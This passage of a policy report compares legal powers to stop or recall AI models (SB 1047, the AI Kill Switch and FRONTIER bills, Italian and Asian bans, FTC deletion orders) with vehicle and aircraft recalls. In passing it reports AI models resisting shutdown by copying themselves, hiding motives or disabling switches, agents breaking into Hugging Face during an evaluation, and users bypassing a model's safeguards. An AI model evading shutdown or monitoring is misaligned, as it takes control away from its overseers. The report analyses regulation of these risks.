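BIS's next formal rule on remote access controlled hardware. The interim rule of 16 November requires a licence to ship advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. Because the rule applies to shipping the chips, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. This is more cautious than Lutnick's position in June, but it doesn't withdraw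 his claim about models.

The department could also add a model to the control list publicly. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category on the list for items that need control before officials have written a permanent description. An entry there with technical thresholds would apply to every developer, and providers could check before a release whether they needed a licence.

### Italy: ChatGPT and DeepSeek

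On 30 March 2023, three years before the Fable 5 order, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not inform the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. The Garante used its power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to limit data processing temporarily. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT the next day. The order did not require OpenAI to withdraw a model, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type.

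In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return to Italy. OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the block, with the same underlying model. These changes addressed the complaints about notice and age better than the complaint about training data, because the model had already been trained on that data.

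The Garante had more difficulty with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular around the world, the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The Garante set no end date for the order and, unlike with ChatGPT, has not announced the chatbot's return. The order could not affect people who ran DeepSeek's open-weight model themselves, because a copy on an Italian company's own server sends nothing to China.

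Italy could act alone in both cases because neither company then had a base in the EU. Once a company has one, the privacy authority of the country where it is based normally leads, and the others can take only temporary urgent measures. OpenAI's European base is now in Ireland, so Italy would find it harder to issue another order like the one it made against the company in 2023.

### Indonesia and Malaysia: Grok

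In January 2026 users were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same on 11 January. The Malaysian regulator had sent notices to xAI and the social network X earlier that month, and found that their responses relied too heavily on users to report harmful images.

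The governments did not need xAI's cooperation, because telecoms companies within their borders carried out the blocks. But users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and the model kept running everywhere else. The blocks worked better as pressure. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises.

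Both governments targeted a function of a consumer product, and neither tried to stop other companies from building on the model. Under the AI Act, an equivalent case would probably begin with the rules for AI systems, which now include the EU's ban on such tools.

### Deleting a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has required companies to destroy models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The settlement, which became final that May, required Everalbum to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had trained on customers'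 photos. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar requirement in December 2023, along with a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

Deletion is meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. It is permanent, though the company can train a new model on lawful data. It therefore goes beyond a recall under Article 93, after which a provider could keep the weights, repair the model and bring it back. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said that its latest model no longer used the customers' photos, so the settlement had little effect on it.

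European privacy authorities can probably also order a company to erase a model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, listed the measures they can take against a model that a company developed unlawfully. These range from a fine or a temporary limit on processing to ordering the company to erase the training data and, depending on the facts, the model itself.

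The models in the FTC's cases each did one job, and a company could replace them without great expense. In a general-purpose model, by contrast, the unlawful data may be a tiny part of the training data, but developers have no reliable way to remove its influence completely without retraining the model. Deleting the model would destroy years of mostly lawful work, and a provider would argue that a filter or a fine was enough.

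## The duty to be able to shut a model down: SB 1047 and the federal bills of 2026

Fable 5 went offline within hours in June 2026 because Anthropic could switch it off. No American law requires a developer to keep that ability. California's legislature tried to create such a duty in 2024 with SB 1047, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed bills of their own. One would impose the duty and also let the government order a model stopped. Another would only grant the government that power, and a third would only impose the duty.

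### What SB 1047 would have required

California's Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the state Senate followed a day later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "full shutdown" as the developer stopping the training of a covered model and the running of any covered models and derivatives it controls. The definition goes further than Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns models on the market, because it includes training. It does not mention deletion, so a developer could have restarted the model after dealing with the problem.

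The bill required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning training. This timing made sense because a model can behave dangerously in the laboratory before any customer uses it. The bill did not define "promptly".

Until 2027 the bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The company that did this fine-tuning would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty, while a customer who spent less would have had no duties. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, and the cost thresholds would have changed only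 with inflation.

Read literally, the definition of a derivative leaves out a copy that the developer fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars. It includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned below the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold at a cost of more than $10 million. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this omission. A court would probably have treated the copy as a covered model, since its training as a whole had passed the main threshold.

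A sudden shutdown can itself do damage, for example if a power company relies on the model. A developer carrying out a full shutdown would therefore have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could still have gone ahead. To assess that risk, it would have needed to know which customers ran essential services, and it might not have known this if a cloud company resold the model.

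The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. It had to follow the protocol, publish a version without trade secrets and other sensitive material, and show the full text to California's Attorney General on request. These requirements may have been the more useful part of the duty, because a company that hosts its own model can nearly always switch it off, but outsiders rarely know what would lead the company to do so.

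Companies that operate large computing clusters would have had a matching duty. A cluster counted if its machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and it could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check who the customer was and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company could then have shut down a model running on its machines if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its own systems.

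### Who could have ordered a shutdown

No official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The developer and the cluster operator would each have decided when to use their own switch. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but its task would have been to approve regulations, such as the yearly change to the thresholds.

The Attorney General could have sued a developer for violating the bill and asked the court for an injunction. Two of the bill's rules would have given such a lawsuit a good chance of stopping a model. The first would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples of critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500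 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second rule would have required the developer to follow its protocol as written. If the developer had promised in the protocol to shut a model down in certain circumstances and failed to, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to enforce the promise.

Any compulsory shutdown would therefore have needed a judge's order, and the Attorney General would first have had to show a violation in court. Commerce did not have to present its evidence to a court in June 2026. An emergency injunction can take days, though, and a judge may hesitate to take a widely used product offline when the technical evidence is disputed.

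If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. A cluster operator without a working shutdown switch would have faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related ones.

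### Why the duty covered only the developer's own copies

Early drafts of SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut a model down only until it had determined that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. A marked-up draft from April 2024, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls this determination a "limited duty exemption". A later draft required the developer to provide only "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous. A California Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption, and the shutdown duty in the final text has no end date.

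Supporters of open-weight models had a more basic objection. If a full shutdown had to include every copy, a company that published its weights could not comply, because it cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. To be sure of complying, companies would have had to keep their weights secret. Universities and small companies that build on published models would then have lost access to the most capable ones, even though the bill did not explicitly ban publishing weights.

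Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that developers would not have to shut down models that were no longer in their possession, and amendments in mid-2024 made this explicit. That July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the bill's duty to report safety incidents as covering only derivatives "within the control of the developer". The final text applies the same limit to the full shutdown.

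Even after the amendment, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that programs they had downloaded and built on might be deleted. The amended shutdown clause gave no grounds for that fear. Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about other clauses. Their duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm was not limited to copies they controlled, so a cautious company might still have decided not to publish its weights.

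Limiting the duty to copies the developer controls made it possible to comply, but removed most of the duty's effect on models with published weights, which are the hardest to stop. Their developer could have carried out a full shutdown by stopping training and turning off its own service, even if downloaded copies kept running. The duty on cluster operators would have helped little, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one and would seldom have triggered that duty.

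The bill also did not define "controlled". A model running on machines the developer rents is presumably under the developer's control, but a model that a cloud company offers through its own service might not be, even if the developer has a contractual right to make the company stop. In that case, a full shutdown could have left a widely used copy online.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would have applied strict standards to even the most basic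 functions of a large model. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom did not single out the shutdown duty, and his objections apply less well to it than to the rest of the bill. A developer has to know before training whether it must build a switch, and at that point it knows its budget but not the model's capabilities or users. Complying also costs little for a company that hosts its own model. His argument about small, dangerous models is still good, since SB 1047 would not have required their developers to have a switch.

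A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a developer may choose to include a shutdown among its responses.

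### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, so most or all of it predates OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The press treated that disclosure as the reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties for the introduced bill as the draft does.

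The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. These conditions could cover a cloud company that resells someone else's model, but they probably exclude a developer that only publishes weights, because a download is not much like a hosted service.

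The revenue condition could delay the bill's application to new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means the individual model, the bill would not have applied to it until 2027 at the earliest. The Department of Homeland Security could avoid this delay by counting revenue from all of a company's covered models, or by changing the definition, which the bill requires it to update every year.

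Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, it would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days, after the binding rules.

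The companies must also be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. The bill requires only this ability, and a company could refuse to suspend an account unless it received an order. Even so, some companies might find it easier to suspend a user than to argue with the department that regulates them.

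A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, and the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An incident is covered if, outside structured testing, the system:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
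- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only unintended behaviour of the second kind has to cause harm to trigger the government's power. A model that secretly disabled its monitoring would trigger it even if nobody was hurt.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. If the Secretary then finds that such an incident has taken place, the order can require any proportionate step, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within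 five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, after a hearing, and other violations $2 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times what the technology earns in a day. A company that earns $40 billion a year from its models takes in about $110 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to obey. The bill also excuses violations that result from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could try to use this clause to excuse the failure the bill is meant to prevent.

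The bill might not have applied to either of the incidents that drew attention to it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in involved an OpenAI model and another that the company had not yet released, and it began during an internal evaluation. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and it does not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. The department could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents had left their closed environment, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. That reading is reasonable, but a company facing $20 million a day in penalties would contest it.

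The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would not have qualified, because people had tricked the model into helping them. The model had not pursued a goal of its own or caused the required damage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the department must wait until an incident has happened.

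### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026; H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also introduced on 23 July, would let the Commerce Secretary act before an incident by suspending or restricting a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill names internal use, an order could cover a laboratory test like the one at OpenAI, which Article 93 probably does not cover. The power applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

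A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk qualifies only if the model would contribute by providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

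This definition would partly settle the argument between Anthropic and the government over Fable 5. Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do the same things. The bill exempts information that people can find in substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on the information being available from a rival's chatbot. The developer could still argue that help offered by several public models is "publicly available". The government would also have to show that the bypass threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, and the published accounts of Amazon's findings fall far short of showing that.

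The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and lapse within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order and would have to show the developer the information behind it. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

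The order must state any steps the developer can take to get it lifted. The Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted. Lutnick's June letter gave no reasons and specified no safeguards that would have ended the restriction. The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the other bills to what Anthropic had asked for, a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

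The bill gives the courts a smaller role than Anthropic might have wanted. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under this bill a similar order could have been issued and lifted without a judge examining the evidence. The public might not learn the reasons for the order either, because the Secretary must publish final orders but only has to send provisional ones to Congress within three days.

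The bill would also make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop an action that broke this rule. Commerce could not send another letter like the one in June and justify it as preventing a catastrophe. If it gave a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence, the developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult if the letter did not explain the decision.

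The FRONTIER Act treats modified models more strictly than the AI Act does. Unless the order says otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act also covers every version that anyone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and new models trained in substantial part on its answers. Under the AI Act, the EU would need to make a separate request for a modified version with a new provider, and it is unclear whether a distilled model counts as the same model.

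An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that kept selling the model on the developer's behalf would probably be in breach, but a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier would not, even though the order would on paper apply to that copy. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

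The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such duty. The penalties still give developers a strong reason to have one. The bill focuses more on finding dangers early. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess them. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

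### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the simplest version. He told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company would decide when to use it, without federal involvement.

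On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which requires no formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said Congress should first understand the technology better, and warned that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a cause of further delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

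The bill would not have changed the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic could already shut the model down but refused when the government first asked. Requiring that ability helps when a company wants to stop a model and can't, but the June dispute was about who should decide whether to stop it.

### Objections and replies

Paul's worry about breadth applies more to Kennedy's bill than to Lieu's, whose thresholds exclude nearly every company that makes software for doctors. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would stop working when the model did, so Paul's example describes a real drawback of using a kill switch. Lieu's bill addresses this by having the department consider backup systems and earlier versions.

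The switch may also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that capable models may know they could be switched off, and can respond by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. It says that models have already been caught trying all three. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to require a reliable switch and test it before an emergency. In a statement on Lieu's bill reported by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control.

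A duty on the developer is still weak protection against a model that has copied itself to other people's computers, for the same reason that it is weak with open weights. SB 1047 would at least have required cloud companies to be able to cut off customers with enough computing power to train such a model. Neither House bill places a general duty of this kind on cloud companies, though it would be useful in the situation Semafor describes.

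The remaining disagreement is about whom to trust with the decision to shut a model down. A company has reason to delay shutting down a popular model because it would lose money. A government can use the power against a company it dislikes, and critics suspected this in June because of Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. Kennedy's bill avoids political misuse by leaving the decision to the company, but offers no remedy if the company is wrong. Lieu's bill requires an incident, which is hard to fabricate, but waiting for one is too late when officials have seen the danger in advance. The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action and relies on stated reasons, deadlines and hearings to prevent abuse. Its safeguards are the most thorough, though the Commerce Secretary would rule on the developer's objections to the Secretary's own provisional order.

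### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

By 26 November neither House bill had left committee. Lieu's was with the Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a Senate vote on any AI bill.

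Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu may find that easier than most sponsors, because Democrats will control the new House and on 18 November elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. He told Bloomberg Government that Congress could still pass his bill before January.

The House sponsors also disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary names SB 53 among the laws it targets. Lieu would reject a federal standard that prevents states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal rules, but a week later had not published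 new bill text.

None of the three subjects in the introduced bill covers a state duty to maintain a shutdown capability. California could therefore argue that it was still free to pass SB 1047's shutdown clause again, even if the FRONTIER Act became law.

| Text | Who must be able to stop a model | Who may order a stop | On what ground | Which copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of covered models, and operators of large computing clusters for certain customers | No official, but a court could at the Attorney General's request | A violation, such as releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Copies the developer controls |
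| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies that offer a covered system and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | Copies the covered company operates |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No express duty | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Copies held by the developer, its affiliates and those acting with them, including modified versions |
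| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models in the United States | Nobody outside the company | The company's own judgement | Models sold in the United States, with no stated rule for downloaded copies |

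## Product recalls of cars, aircraft and consumer goods as a comparison

The House bills would create a new power over AI models, but American regulators have been able to make companies fix or take back other dangerous products for about fifty years. Five features of those recalls matter for the comparison: what counts as a defect, who has to act, how the company finds the affected products, what customers get, and how many products the company fixes. American car law uses "recall" more broadly than the AI Act does, to mean a formal campaign to remedy a safety defect in vehicles already sold. The owner usually keeps the car.

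### How a car recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates car safety in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, the agency does not approve vehicles before manufacturers build them, so it often looks closely at a design only after something has gone wrong. A manufacturer must recall a vehicle if it breaches a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the defect breaks no specific rule. The European Commission, by contrast, needs initial evidence of an infringement before it can issue an interim order against an AI model.

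NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes how the manufacturer carries out a recall. The manufacturer files a report that identifies the vehicles, explains the danger and offers a free remedy. It must write to owners within 60 days, and again later if the repair is not ready by then. It then reports its progress every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. Each car has an identification number, and registration records show who owns it. Dealers may not sell a new car under recall until they have fixed it, as Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall division, reminded Tesla in a 2023 letter. But federal law does not require owners to have their recalled cars repaired.

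Many owners never have their recalled vehicles fixed. Among light vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022, 61 percent had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. The annual figure ranged from 52 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2022. These are the manufacturers' own counts, which NHTSA cannot verify.

Recalls fix a smaller share of cars when the remedy is delayed. When a company offered the remedy within 60 days, it typically fixed about 80 percent of the cars, compared with about 50 percent when it took a year or more. Older cars are also harder to reach because they change hands and rarely go back to a dealer. Some cars with defective Takata air bags were up to 20 years old when the recalls began, and Mercedes-Benz fixed only 12 percent of its cars in those recalls, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls.

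### Orders and negotiations

NHTSA processed 1,000 recalls in 2023, covering more than 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. The agency can order a recall, but manufacturers file nearly all of them themselves, often after the agency has asked them to. Ordering a recall is slow because NHTSA must first publish its reasons, hear from the company and be ready to defend its decision in court. In spring 2023 it asked ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million air-bag inflators, some of which had exploded and thrown metal fragments into cars. ARC refused. That September NHTSA issued an initial decision that about 52 million inflators were defective, and a year later it still had not issued a final order.

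A regulator can also put pressure on a company by warning the public. In March 2021 Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident with its Tread+ treadmill. On 17 April the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2021) warned consumers about the machine after finding one death and dozens of incidents in which it had pulled children underneath. The law normally requires the CPSC to give a company 15 days' notice before naming its product, but the agency can act sooner if public safety requires it.

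Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" (Retail TouchPoints, *Peloton Recalls all Treadmills Following Reports of 70 Injuries and One Death*, 2021). The warning did not entitle owners to a refund or repair (Fortune, 2021). But on 5 May, 18 days after the warning, the CPSC and Peloton announced a "voluntary" recall with a full refund, and Peloton stopped selling the Tread+. The recall covered about 125,000 machines (Southern Maryland News Net, *Peloton Recalls Tread and Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Dies*, 2021). For owners who kept theirs, Peloton added a software lock that required a four-digit passcode.

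The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on companies to recall products voluntarily. Congress gave it the power to order food recalls in 2011, and it first used that power in 2018, against a seller of contaminated products made from the plant kratom. It still cannot order a recall of most prescription drugs.

### Emergency powers over drugs and aircraft

The federal government has a stronger power over drugs: the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately, before any hearing, if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA. The power has led to one suspension, in July 1977, when Joseph Califano acted against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. He allowed about 90 days before general sales ended so that doctors could move their patients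 to other treatments. Anthropic's customers had no such transition period when Fable 5 went offline.

Aviation regulators are more willing to stop a product at once. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. It was the model's second fatal crash in five months. About 40 countries barred the aircraft while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. On 13 March the agency reversed its position, and its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the 737-8 and 737-9 with immediate effect.

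In a notice to foreign regulators a week later, the FAA (2019) said the investigations had found "some similarities between the two accidents", but did not claim to have established a common cause. Boeing said it was still confident in the aircraft but recommended suspending the global fleet (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). The US grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

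The order applied to the airlines, because they operate the planes. A regulator can easily check compliance with such an order, since every airliner is on a national register and air traffic control can see its flights.

### Tesla's recalls by software update

Tesla's driver-assistance recalls are closer to what would happen with an AI model, because Tesla repaired the cars by sending them new software. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA asked the company to recall cars with a test version of "Full Self-Driving", which could break traffic rules at certain intersections and where speed limits changed. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall 362,758 cars, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023).

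Tesla called the recall voluntary. NHTSA said that Tesla had acted "as required by law and after discussions with NHTSA" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023), and Fortune (2023) wrote that regulators had "pressured" the company. These descriptions are compatible because NHTSA asked for the recall but never ordered it.

The larger recall, of the Autosteer lane-keeping feature, took much longer to agree, almost 28 months from the start of the investigation. NHTSA opened that investigation in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer switched on. It went on to review 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says the company agreed to a recall on 5 December 2023, again without accepting the agency's analysis. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla planned to start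 sending the update a week later.

The update reached a far larger share of cars than an ordinary repair does. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90 percent of the cars had it by the end of March 2024 and 98 percent by the fifth quarterly report. Even so, nearly 24,000 cars still lacked the Autosteer update at the end of 2025. Tesla's mechanical recalls went more slowly. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) shows that 79 percent of cars with a seat-belt fault had been dealt with by the fifth report and 87 percent by the eighth. For a loose seat frame, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) shows 79 percent after eleven quarters.

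These figures count installed updates but do not show whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining the Autosteer remedy after 20 further crashes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Similarly, the number of users who receive an AI provider's newly trained filter does not show whether the filter works.

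NHTSA does not treat every patch as a recall. Tesla's Smart Summon feature, which lets an owner move a parked car by phone, caused some minor collisions. Tesla released a series of updates, and in April 2026 NHTSA ended its investigation without a recall because the incidents were few and not severe (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). The agency expressly did not rule out a defect (Electrek). In early 2025, by contrast, Tesla formally recalled about 376,000 cars for a power-steering fault that it also fixed remotely (Quartz 2026).

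The engineering can be the same with or without a recall, but a recall also involves publishing a description of the defect and regular progress reports, and notifying each owner. AI providers change their models and filters all the time, so a recall law for models would have to specify which changes require these steps. If it covered every patch, providers might put off small safety fixes to avoid the paperwork.

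### Tracing and stopping copies of a model

A provider can stop a hosted model far more completely than a manufacturer can recall a car, because it doesn't have to track down each user. Fable 5 went offline on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived, while Tesla needed months to update 90 percent of its cars. But Tesla's customers had a working car throughout. Withdrawing a hosted model is more like grounding an aircraft, because everyone loses the use of it, including people who never used the dangerous function.

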